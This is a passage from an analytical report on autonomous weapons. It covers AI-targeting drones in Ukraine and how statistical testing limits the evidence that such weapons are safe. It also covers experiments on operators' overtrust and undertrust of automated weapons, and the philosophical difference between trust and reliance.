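Further evidence comes from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an August investigation by *The New York Times*, based on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it. The drones were Molniyas with cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Experts who read the unencrypted software said it showed which kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that it then chose a target there, such as a gas tank.

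The missing antennas are good evidence that no operator picked the final target in flight. The evidence that the drone could pick a target itself is its software, and the public depends on Ukrainian experts for an account of what that software does. Reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

The attack also provides little evidence of how well the recognition worked. The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Other drones in these attacks failed to explode. People had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, whether or not the software had found the gas tanks.

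Russia and Ukraine both appear to be moving further towards weapons that recognise their own targets. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests. In Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, from October, Ukrainian soldiers said that people still decide whether to attack. The Russian state outlet RT (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser, acknowledged in September that Russia was ahead and that Ukraine did not yet use the technology on a large scale. RT has an obvious interest in publicising this, but its report matches the Ukrainian accounts.

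### The Bullfrog anti-drone gun

The US Marine Corps chose a gun called the Bullfrog in July 2026 to defend against drones. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* describes it as an autonomous weapon already in the field that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Automatic aiming alone would not meet the directive's definition, because a person may still select the target or decide whether to fire. The American manufacturer, Allen Control Systems, has said that the gun could work without an operator but that a person currently approves its shots. If so, the Bullfrog can run in more than one mode, much like the Patriot.

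The Bullfrog has no public combat record. Its task is easier than the V2U's in one respect, because there are usually fewer civilian objects in the air than on the ground. However, small drones from both sides may look alike, and bullets that miss may fall on people, as with the land-based Phalanx.

### Civilians and surrendering soldiers

GIGA states that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters in complex urban areas. This is plausible, but GIGA gives no error rates. It also says that two of the weapons it lists as autonomous have a human in the loop, so some of its evidence concerns operators' choices.

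The known cases are too few and too vague to show how often these weapons attack civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia the first that Ukraine has documented. But CSIS had written in April that Russia continued to use the V2U despite civilian casualties. CSIS gives no number, and these casualties may have been injuries, or deaths that investigators could not firmly attribute to the software. UN monitors count civilians killed and injured by short-range drones in Ukraine, but they do not record separately whether a pilot or a program chose the target. No one has published how many attacks the V2U has made or how often it has passed over civilians without attacking.

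Telling soldiers from civilians would be hard even with good software. Calibre Defence considers armoured vehicles and howitzers easy to recognise because little else looks like them. But both armies often travel to the front in ordinary civilian vehicles, and a camera could hardly identify these as military unless it filmed soldiers getting in. Developers therefore have to either accept attacks on civilian vehicles or exclude all ordinary vehicles and give up many military targets.

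The same problem applies to people on foot. According to RT, Beskrestnov said that Russian systems can recognise a soldier by his weapon. In another RT report (2026), a Russian commander claimed that drones pick out Ukrainian uniforms. Neither claim came with test results. A drone that looked for weapons might spare a soldier who had dropped his rifle but attack a policeman or a hunter. One that looked for uniforms could attack medics, the wounded and soldiers who are surrendering.

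International law forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they intend to surrender or who are too badly wounded to fight. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones since at least 2023, but in the known cases a pilot saw the gesture and did not attack. Software that chooses targets would need to recognise that gesture too, and no army or manufacturer appears to have published a test of whether its software can.

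## How much evidence would show that such a weapon is safe?

Suppose an army tested whether its targeting software spares soldiers who surrender, and the software spared all 100 people in the trial. Software that attacks three in every hundred surrendering soldiers would still pass such a trial about one time in twenty. A record without errors therefore never rules out every error rate above zero, and the fewer chances the weapon had to go wrong, the higher its error rate could be. Years of service without an error are evidence of safety only if the weapon encountered situations in which it could have made one.

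### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an engagement is an unintended one. The weapon gets through one engagement without such an error with probability 1 − p. If the engagements are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible p, statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

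Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. Showing that a weapon's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 engagements without an error. If one error occurs, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

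Few automated weapons have fired that often. The table applies the rule to some of the combat records described earlier, on the generous assumption that none of them contains a mistake:

| Record | Engagements | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx aboard USS Gravely, 2024 | 1 | 95% |
| Land-based Phalanx, intercepts up to March 2008 | 100 | 3% |
| Iron Dome, intercepts in the wars of 2012 and 2014 | about 1,150 | 0.26% |
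| Needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The real bounds would be less certain, because these are counts of successful intercepts and leave out any shots at the wrong target.

Some statisticians find the rule too pessimistic because it gives the worst plausible rate rather than the most likely one, and ignores what people knew before the first trial. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds, as an analyst might for a weapon's radar, computer and gun. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and so recommends combining the clean record with prior knowledge.

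That advice is sound if the prior knowledge is good, but organisations can badly misjudge their own machines. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites Richard Feynman's inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer. An army that began as confident as those managers would need very little testing to conclude that its weapon was safe.

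### Two errors in eleven engagements

The Patriot's record in 2003 contains errors, so the rule of three does not apply. Two mistakes in 11 engagements is a rate of 18%, but a weapon with quite a different underlying rate could easily have produced the same result. The exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%. There would be a 2.5% chance of two or more errors in 11 engagements if the true rate were at the lower end, and the same chance of two or fewer if it were at the upper end.

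The Patriot's true error rate might therefore have been anywhere from one in 50 engagements to one in two. Even this wide range somewhat understates the uncertainty, because it treats the two losses as independent, although the second followed partly from a precaution that commanders had introduced after the first.

Now suppose the batteries had spent 10,000 hours on watch. This figure is invented, but the two errors are the same:

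| Base | Error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% per engagement | 2% to 52% |
| 10,000 hours on watch | one error per 5,000 hours | one per 1,400 hours to one per 41,000 hours |

One error per 5,000 hours sounds far better, since a battery on constant watch would then run for nearly seven months between errors. Another 10,000 hours without an attack would halve the rate again, even if the weapon did nothing in that time. The invented number of hours is plausible. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 US Patriot units in a 30-day war, and if all of them had been on watch around the clock, they would have logged 28,800 hours.

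Whether to measure failures per hour or per demand depends on what triggers them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a rate per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, they recommend the probability of failure per demand. An air defence battery is mostly like the shutdown system, but a rate per hour still suits a fault that could make a gun fire with nothing in front of it.

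For friendly fire, each friendly aircraft that the radar observes is also a demand, because the weapon must leave it alone. Scharre shows that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces, which a policymaker might well accept as 99.99% safe, would attack them about 200 times in a campaign with two million such encounters. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million encounters without an attack. Radars can record that many fairly quickly, but mostly in peacetime, when traffic and crews behave differently than they would in war.

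### When the arithmetic does not hold

The rule of three assumes that every trial is independent and carries the same risk. Combat often breaks both assumptions. Engagements tend to come in bursts, against the same kind of target in the same weather. If 3,000 failure-free engagements came from 30 large raids, and engagements within a raid tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence would be closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10% instead of 0.1%. The risk can also change while the weapon sits in place, as it did at Dhahran, where the Patriot's clock error grew the longer the system ran.

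Safety is harder to show when the software changes, because a correction may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program. The only direct way to gain confidence in the new version is to run it for a long time without failure. Taken strictly, this means that testers must count failure-free running time from zero after each update, so a program that developers often retrain might never accumulate much.

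Discarding a weapon's whole record after a software change seems too strict when the change is small and clearly separate from the decision to fire. But someone then has to judge how much of the old record still applies, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

A weapon can also encounter conditions that its past record does not cover. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down when they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The designers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software, and no number of flights on one side of the line would have exposed the fault.

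In war, an enemy also studies the weapon, looking for situations in which it fails and trying to recreate them, whereas ordinary testing only samples situations. Suppose a weapon errs only in a situation that arises by chance once in 10,000 engagements. Once an enemy can produce that situation at will, that rate is no longer a guide to how often the weapon will err. Scharre regards this as the main difference between weapons and other hazardous machines such as airliners and nuclear plants, whose operators all want them to work safely. A weapon's record against one enemy is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against the next, and it becomes outdated even against the same enemy.

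### One flaw in many weapons

Scharre's most important argument is that a whole fleet of identical weapons might fail in the same way before anyone could intervene, even if each weapon errs less often than a person would. Different people in the same situation often make different mistakes, but identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably present in all of them.

An average error rate conceals this, as an invented example shows. Two forces each carry out 1,000 engagements a day for 1,000 days. In one, crews make independent mistakes at a rate of 1 in 1,000, or about one a day. The other is a fleet of identical weapons that makes no mistakes until the last day, when some condition triggers a shared flaw and all 1,000 engagements go wrong. Both forces end with the same average error rate. But before the last day, the fleet has completed 999,000 engagements without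 a mistake, and anyone who applied the rule of three would put its error rate below about three in a million.

A shared flaw can do more harm when the weapon operates for longer or carries more ammunition. Scharre compares weapons that attack radars. An American HARM missile, which a crew fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, but it destroys itself in the attack and so can attack only one. A reusable drone with several missiles and the same faulty seeker could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. A person who had to approve each shot could stop after the first bad result.

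Scharre probably overstates how varied human errors are. Crews who share training and a faulty radar picture can also make the same mistake, as Patriot crews did in 2003. But people can notice what has happened and change what they do, whereas weapons with no link to people would carry on as before.

### The limits of software testing

Engineers in civil aviation and nuclear power met these problems long before the current debate about autonomous weapons. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), took a typical requirement for an aircraft's control system, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure:

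| Copies running at once | Expected length of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still be too little for a reliable estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

Correcting each fault that appears in testing and projecting the improvement forward does not avoid the need for long tests. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and the rest are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini found this in data from a military-style command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. One program that Butler and Finelli studied would have had to keep improving through 23 corrections to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last fault alone would have taken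 about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a long run without any failure should lead people to expect. They treated the program's failure rate as unknown and updated an initial belief about it with the evidence. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a program with T clean hours behind it will run for another t hours is:

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours, and only a 9% chance of another 10,000 hours without one. Starting with a stronger belief that the weapon is reliable improves the forecast, but the forecast then depends mostly on that belief. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure, and can test for only 1,000, must more or less believe before testing that the weapon will last the million.

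A developer's good record in earlier projects gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a developer's method has succeeded in all of n projects and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, so the new product still has about an 8% chance of falling short.

Engineers have also tried using several programs, written by separate teams, and taking the majority answer. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and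 different programmers make mistakes in handling the same ones. A second recognition program that checks the first might likewise misidentify the same burnt-out truck.

These results do not apply directly to weapons, because few people expect a gun to meet the standard for an airliner's controls. Littlewood and Strigini note that armed forces often accept more risk from a system's own faults in return for better protection against the enemy. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 engagements is a less demanding target than aviation's, and 3,000 trials are feasible in principle, but real engagements are scarce and testing with live missiles is expensive. The much lower rates needed around friendly or civilian aircraft would take too many trials to demonstrate, as with aviation software.

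The reliability that people can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for tests, so there is no universal figure beyond which testing is useless. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 review of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the hard limits that others had read into it.

### Ways around the limits

Simulation is the obvious way to make up for a shortage of real engagements. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Butler and Finelli had already found that it could work even at aviation standards if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing can be done in 16 days. This calculation does not fit a weapon that fires once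 a month, because each engagement involves a long stream of radar or camera data, and someone also has to establish whether the weapon's response was right.

Simulation can supply enough trials, but the results depend on the quality of the simulator. If its designers leave out a condition such as crossing the date line, a billion runs will not reveal the faults it triggers. Three thousand simulated engagements without an error put an upper bound on the error rate only within the simulator. Live trials are still needed to show that the simulator resembles the field, though this may take far fewer trials than testing the weapon by live fire alone.

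Another approach is to field the weapon in stages. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start service under less stringent requirements, if people openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. An army might begin by having crews approve every shot, and record each recommendation and the crew's response. Counting rejected recommendations as well as shots would give more trials. With 300 recommendations and no errors, the bound would be 1%, and with 3,000 it would be 0.1%. Staging works poorly for a weapon that is rarely used in combat, such as the Phalanx at sea.

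Limiting where and when a weapon operates gives it fewer chances to make an error, which is often easier than reducing its error rate. If a weapon has passed n relevant trials without error and a mission gives it m chances to make one, the expected number of errors is at most about 3m/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 error-free trials, that bound is about 0.1 errors for a mission in which the weapon meets ten civilian vehicles, and about ten errors for one in which it meets 1,000.

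Limits also keep a weapon within the conditions that its testers covered. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, turned the risks of autonomous systems into 565 questions for buyers and commanders. Some concern whether tests represented the complexity of the place where the system will operate, and others whether a mission's length or geographical extent undermines the earlier risk assessment. The questions cannot supply a missing error rate, but they can stop a commander from assuming that a rate measured at sea also applies in a town.

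Engineers may even be able to prove mathematically that a weapon's software obeys a simple limit. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems should be designed simply enough to make such proof practical. A program that blocks fire outside a set area could be simple enough, but one that has learned from examples to recognise tanks is not, because it has no written rule to check. Even a sound proof covers only the engineers' description of the system. If the weapon's position reading is wrong, it may fire outside the area even though its software follows the rule.

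The most practical reply is that a weapon only has to be as good as the people it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because surgeons make mistakes too. A lower standard needs less evidence. If crews wrongly attack 1 target in 100, about 300 engagements without a wrongful attack would show that a weapon does better, whereas a standard of 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000.

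The crews' error rate is then as important as the machine's, and it is hardly better known. If the standard were the Patriot's 18% error rate in 2003, about 17 engagements without an error would be enough to show that a weapon met it. If the true rate behind that figure was 2%, it would take about 150. The Patriot's rate also doesn't reflect the crews' errors alone. And a weapon with the same average error rate as the crews could still be more dangerous if all its errors happened on the same day.

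## Do operators trust automated weapons too much or too little?

Crews who supervise a weapon sometimes err by trusting the machine when it is wrong, and sometimes by ignoring it when it is right. In air defence, errors from too much trust are better documented. Yet in surveys about autonomous weapons, senior officers sound more sceptical than trusting.

### Calibrated trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude of expecting an agent to help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Calibrated trust matters for safety, and it means relying on a system as much as its dependability in the situation at hand justifies. Overtrust is relying on the system more than that, and undertrust is relying on it less.

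*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting automation that would have helped "disuse". It uses "abuse" for automating a task without regard for the people who must work with the result. The Patriot's automatic mode is arguably an example of abuse, because Hawley describes it as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

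Trusting an automated weapon too much or too little can cost lives. Suppose an air defence battery raises 100 missile alarms during a heavy raid, and 98 are real. In a quiet week with many friendly flights it raises ten, and only two are real. Overall, 100 of its 110 alarms were correct, or 91%. A crew that relies on this average and fires at every alarm will attack eight friendly aircraft in the quiet week. If the crew instead holds fire during the raid because it remembers the quiet week's false alarms, it may let 98 missiles through. Trust that is right on average can therefore be badly wrong in a particular situation, which is why Lee and See ask whether people's trust changes as the machine's ability changes.

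The Patriot losses of 2003 are the usual example of overtrust. Hawley also warns against trusting too little, because operators who insist on checking each engagement closely can fall behind when many ballistic missiles arrive together.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, then the home of the US Army's air defence school, asked how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question was forwarded to Hawley, who thinks nobody should expect people who monitor automated systems to stay alert for long periods. Monitoring is mentally tiring, and operators who have only been watching are slow to notice something abnormal and to take over.

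Research on this problem began during the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why airborne radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second and occasionally jumped two steps. Volunteers had to press a key when they saw a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour session. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Many later experiments have found the same decline in detection, usually within the first half-hour.

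People also miss rare signals more often, even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Combat signals can be far rarer than the 24 double jumps an hour that Mackworth's volunteers had to find. US Patriot units in the 2003 war had 11 engagements in up to 28,800 hours on watch, which may be only about one every 2,600 hours.

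Monitoring a machine is even harder when it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked after the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between good and poor. They caught nearly all when they had no other task. A long record of steady performance may therefore leave a crew less ready for the next failure, especially when they are busy.

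These experiments answer only part of Vane's question. Mackworth's volunteers had to notice a signal, whereas a Patriot crew gets an alert from the computer and must decide, perhaps within a minute, whether it is right. A fresh operator could notice the alert at once and still accept the computer's wrong label.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes two forms. Errors of omission occur when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission occur when a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The experiments below test only errors of commission.

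In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, but its opinions were in fact random, and it contradicted the participant half the time.

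| Result | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers that participants reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants changed their minds about firing at similar rates. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants deferred to a humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain device that displayed text in 65.1%. Their initial confidence seems to have mattered more. Students who kept their first answer had started out 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who deferred. People were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which would offer some protection against bad advice to attack.

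The participants trusted the robot far more than was warranted, but they could not find this out because nobody told them which answers were correct. Someone who is unsure and assumes the robot was built for the job has a fair reason to defer to it. The study is good evidence that people readily accept advice from a machine whose record they do not know, but weaker evidence about crews who have seen their machine make mistakes.

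A much larger experiment gives a milder impression. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, that they believed came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that more knowledge corrects this.

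This study's result is closer to Holbrook's than it looks, because Horowitz and Kahn's 23% includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to change their answer. If the advice disagreed about half the time, people changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

It is also unclear how much of this was bias, because the rate counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The curve therefore shows who relies more on an algorithm, but not whether that reliance is excessive.

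### Are soldiers different?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had attended university. When the algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, attitudes to AI and some other traits. The paper's raw figures are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, but they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, including those in which its advice was correct.

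The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when its testing was described as unfinished (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, although in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

It is less clear that military training explains the result. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the effect of its admissions.

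The study provides little evidence about undertrust. Its rate of "algorithm aversion", meaning failure to follow correct advice, was 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. But the cadets' rate is based on 516 rounds, which is nearly all of the about 524 easier rounds they should have played with an algorithm (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4 of the 9 test conditions). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues call the measure a proxy that cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

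Surveys of more senior officers suggest caution. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enhanced military technology, whose features varied at random, and rated their trust in it from one to five (Lushenko 2024, *Trust but verify*). Trust fell sharply when the technology carried out lethal strikes without supervision, and rose when it was precise, protected both civilians and friendly forces, and complied with international law. One officer wanted a weapon to be more than 95% accurate before it could strike without a person to hold accountable.

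A month later, nearly 500 trainee officers at US universities answered similar questions. They were more trusting than the senior officers, and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed a great deal to the mission. This finding and the West Point result can both be true, because the West Point study compared cadets with civilians and measured their behavior rather than their stated views.

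*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), a journal article based on the officers' survey, disputes the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The survey shows that officers have clear reasons for trusting one system more than another, but it cannot show how they would act with a missile symbol on the screen and a minute to decide. Officers who say they distrust a weapon may still use it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reported that officers can approve AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them.

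There is little evidence from soldiers handling real weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army project that collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from table-top war games to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. One live-fire trial ended when all three drones had broken, and only four of six soldiers finished a round of practice because a robot malfunctioned. The way soldiers' questionnaire answers correlated suggested that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust. The researchers were still analysing the data and reported no finding on whether soldiers trusted the weapons too much.

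### How the Army and Navy trained their crews

Patriot and Aegis, two systems in service, have similar automatic modes. But Kahn and colleagues argue in a CSET report that the Army taught its Patriot crews to rely more on the machine, while the Navy taught its Aegis crews to rely more on their own judgement.

The Army trained Patriot crews with rote drills and was still confident in the system from 1991. Its guidance from 2002 also made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty and told crews to have other aircraft look at an unidentified contact if possible.

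The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET report, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

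This was undertrust only if the crew understood the system's output and rejected it. The CSET report says that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, while the later West Point paper, which shares an author with it, says that the crew rejected the output. If the sailors misread the screen under stress, more trust in Aegis would not have helped them, though a clearer display might have.

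The Navy manual also shows that scepticism about a machine does not always make a crew slower to fire. It required crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct identification signal came back. A crew that follows this rule may doubt its equipment and still shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The comparison shows that an organisation partly decides how much its operators trust automation, but it cannot establish which approach is safer. It rests mainly on official documents and a few accidents, and the two systems do different work. A ballistic missile gives a crew less time to react than most aircraft do, so the Army had a practical reason to rely on automation.

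### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

*Practice with failures* has some of the best support. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis. The experiment was small, but it agrees with Hawley's recommendation that crews work through "tough cases" and build trust step by step, learning when the system needs closer scrutiny. Hawley adds that simulators are limited because the extreme situations in which people most need to step in are the hardest to train for.

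The case for *general education about AI* is weaker. The West Point result is encouraging, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge can increase reliance before more knowledge reduces it, so a short introductory course might make matters worse. Neither study assigned people to training at random, so neither can settle whether such education helps.

*Showing uncertainty* helped in one relevant experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration*, put 30 pilots in a simulator with an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. The method depends on accurate confidence scores, which image-recognition programs do not always produce.

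*Rotating crews* reduces fatigue. In Mackworth's research, people who alternated half-hours of watching with half-hours of rest avoided most of the decline in vigilance. Rotation would not correct a false label, though, and an air defence unit would need more trained operators to do it. Each operator coming on shift would also have to learn what was in the sky before being much use.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, which reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because participants in the drone task had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

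Less research deals with restoring trust after a failure, though undertrust may well begin there. In work funded by the Dutch defence ministry, Kox (2025) found signs that trust is harder to repair after a machine makes an objectionable choice than after it makes an error. If an air defence system shot down a friendly aircraft, crews might therefore find it harder to trust the system again if they attributed the shot to its decision rather than to a radar fault.

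The percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to combat. The laboratory advisers were wrong about half the time, while a fielded system is usually right, so following it is more often the correct decision. But people also find it harder to catch the rare errors of a usually reliable system. A review that Kahn and colleagues quote in the West Point paper found significantly more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Real crews should benefit from training, colleagues and other sources of information, but they also face fear, noise and fatigue, which most of the experiments left out.

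The West Point paper points out that procedures may instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual operators would not be enough in that case, because an operator who follows the algorithm's bad advice is obeying instructions, and those instructions would need to change.

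## Can a weapon be trusted, or only relied on?

A procedure can require operators to act on an algorithm's advice, but it is less clear that people can trust a machine. Military researchers use the word "trust" broadly. *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes trust as holding certain expectations of a system's behaviour, without crediting it with intentions or morals. Many philosophers would call this reliance. The difference matters in war because a soldier relies on a rifle to work as it did on the range, but trusts a comrade to act well in situations new to them both.

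### Good will and dependable habits

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) says that we rely on people when we count on their habits, fears or interests, and trust them when we count on their good will. Trusting people means accepting that they could do harm while expecting that they won't. Baier's example of reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Soldiers who lay down their arms and put out a white flag, however, trust their enemies not to fire.

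Baier adds that when we trust people with something, we usually leave them some discretion over how to look after it, and they can fail by doing too much. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if she meant well. Most people pick up such limits without instructions, but a drone guarding a convoy has only the limits that its developers wrote down or managed to teach it.

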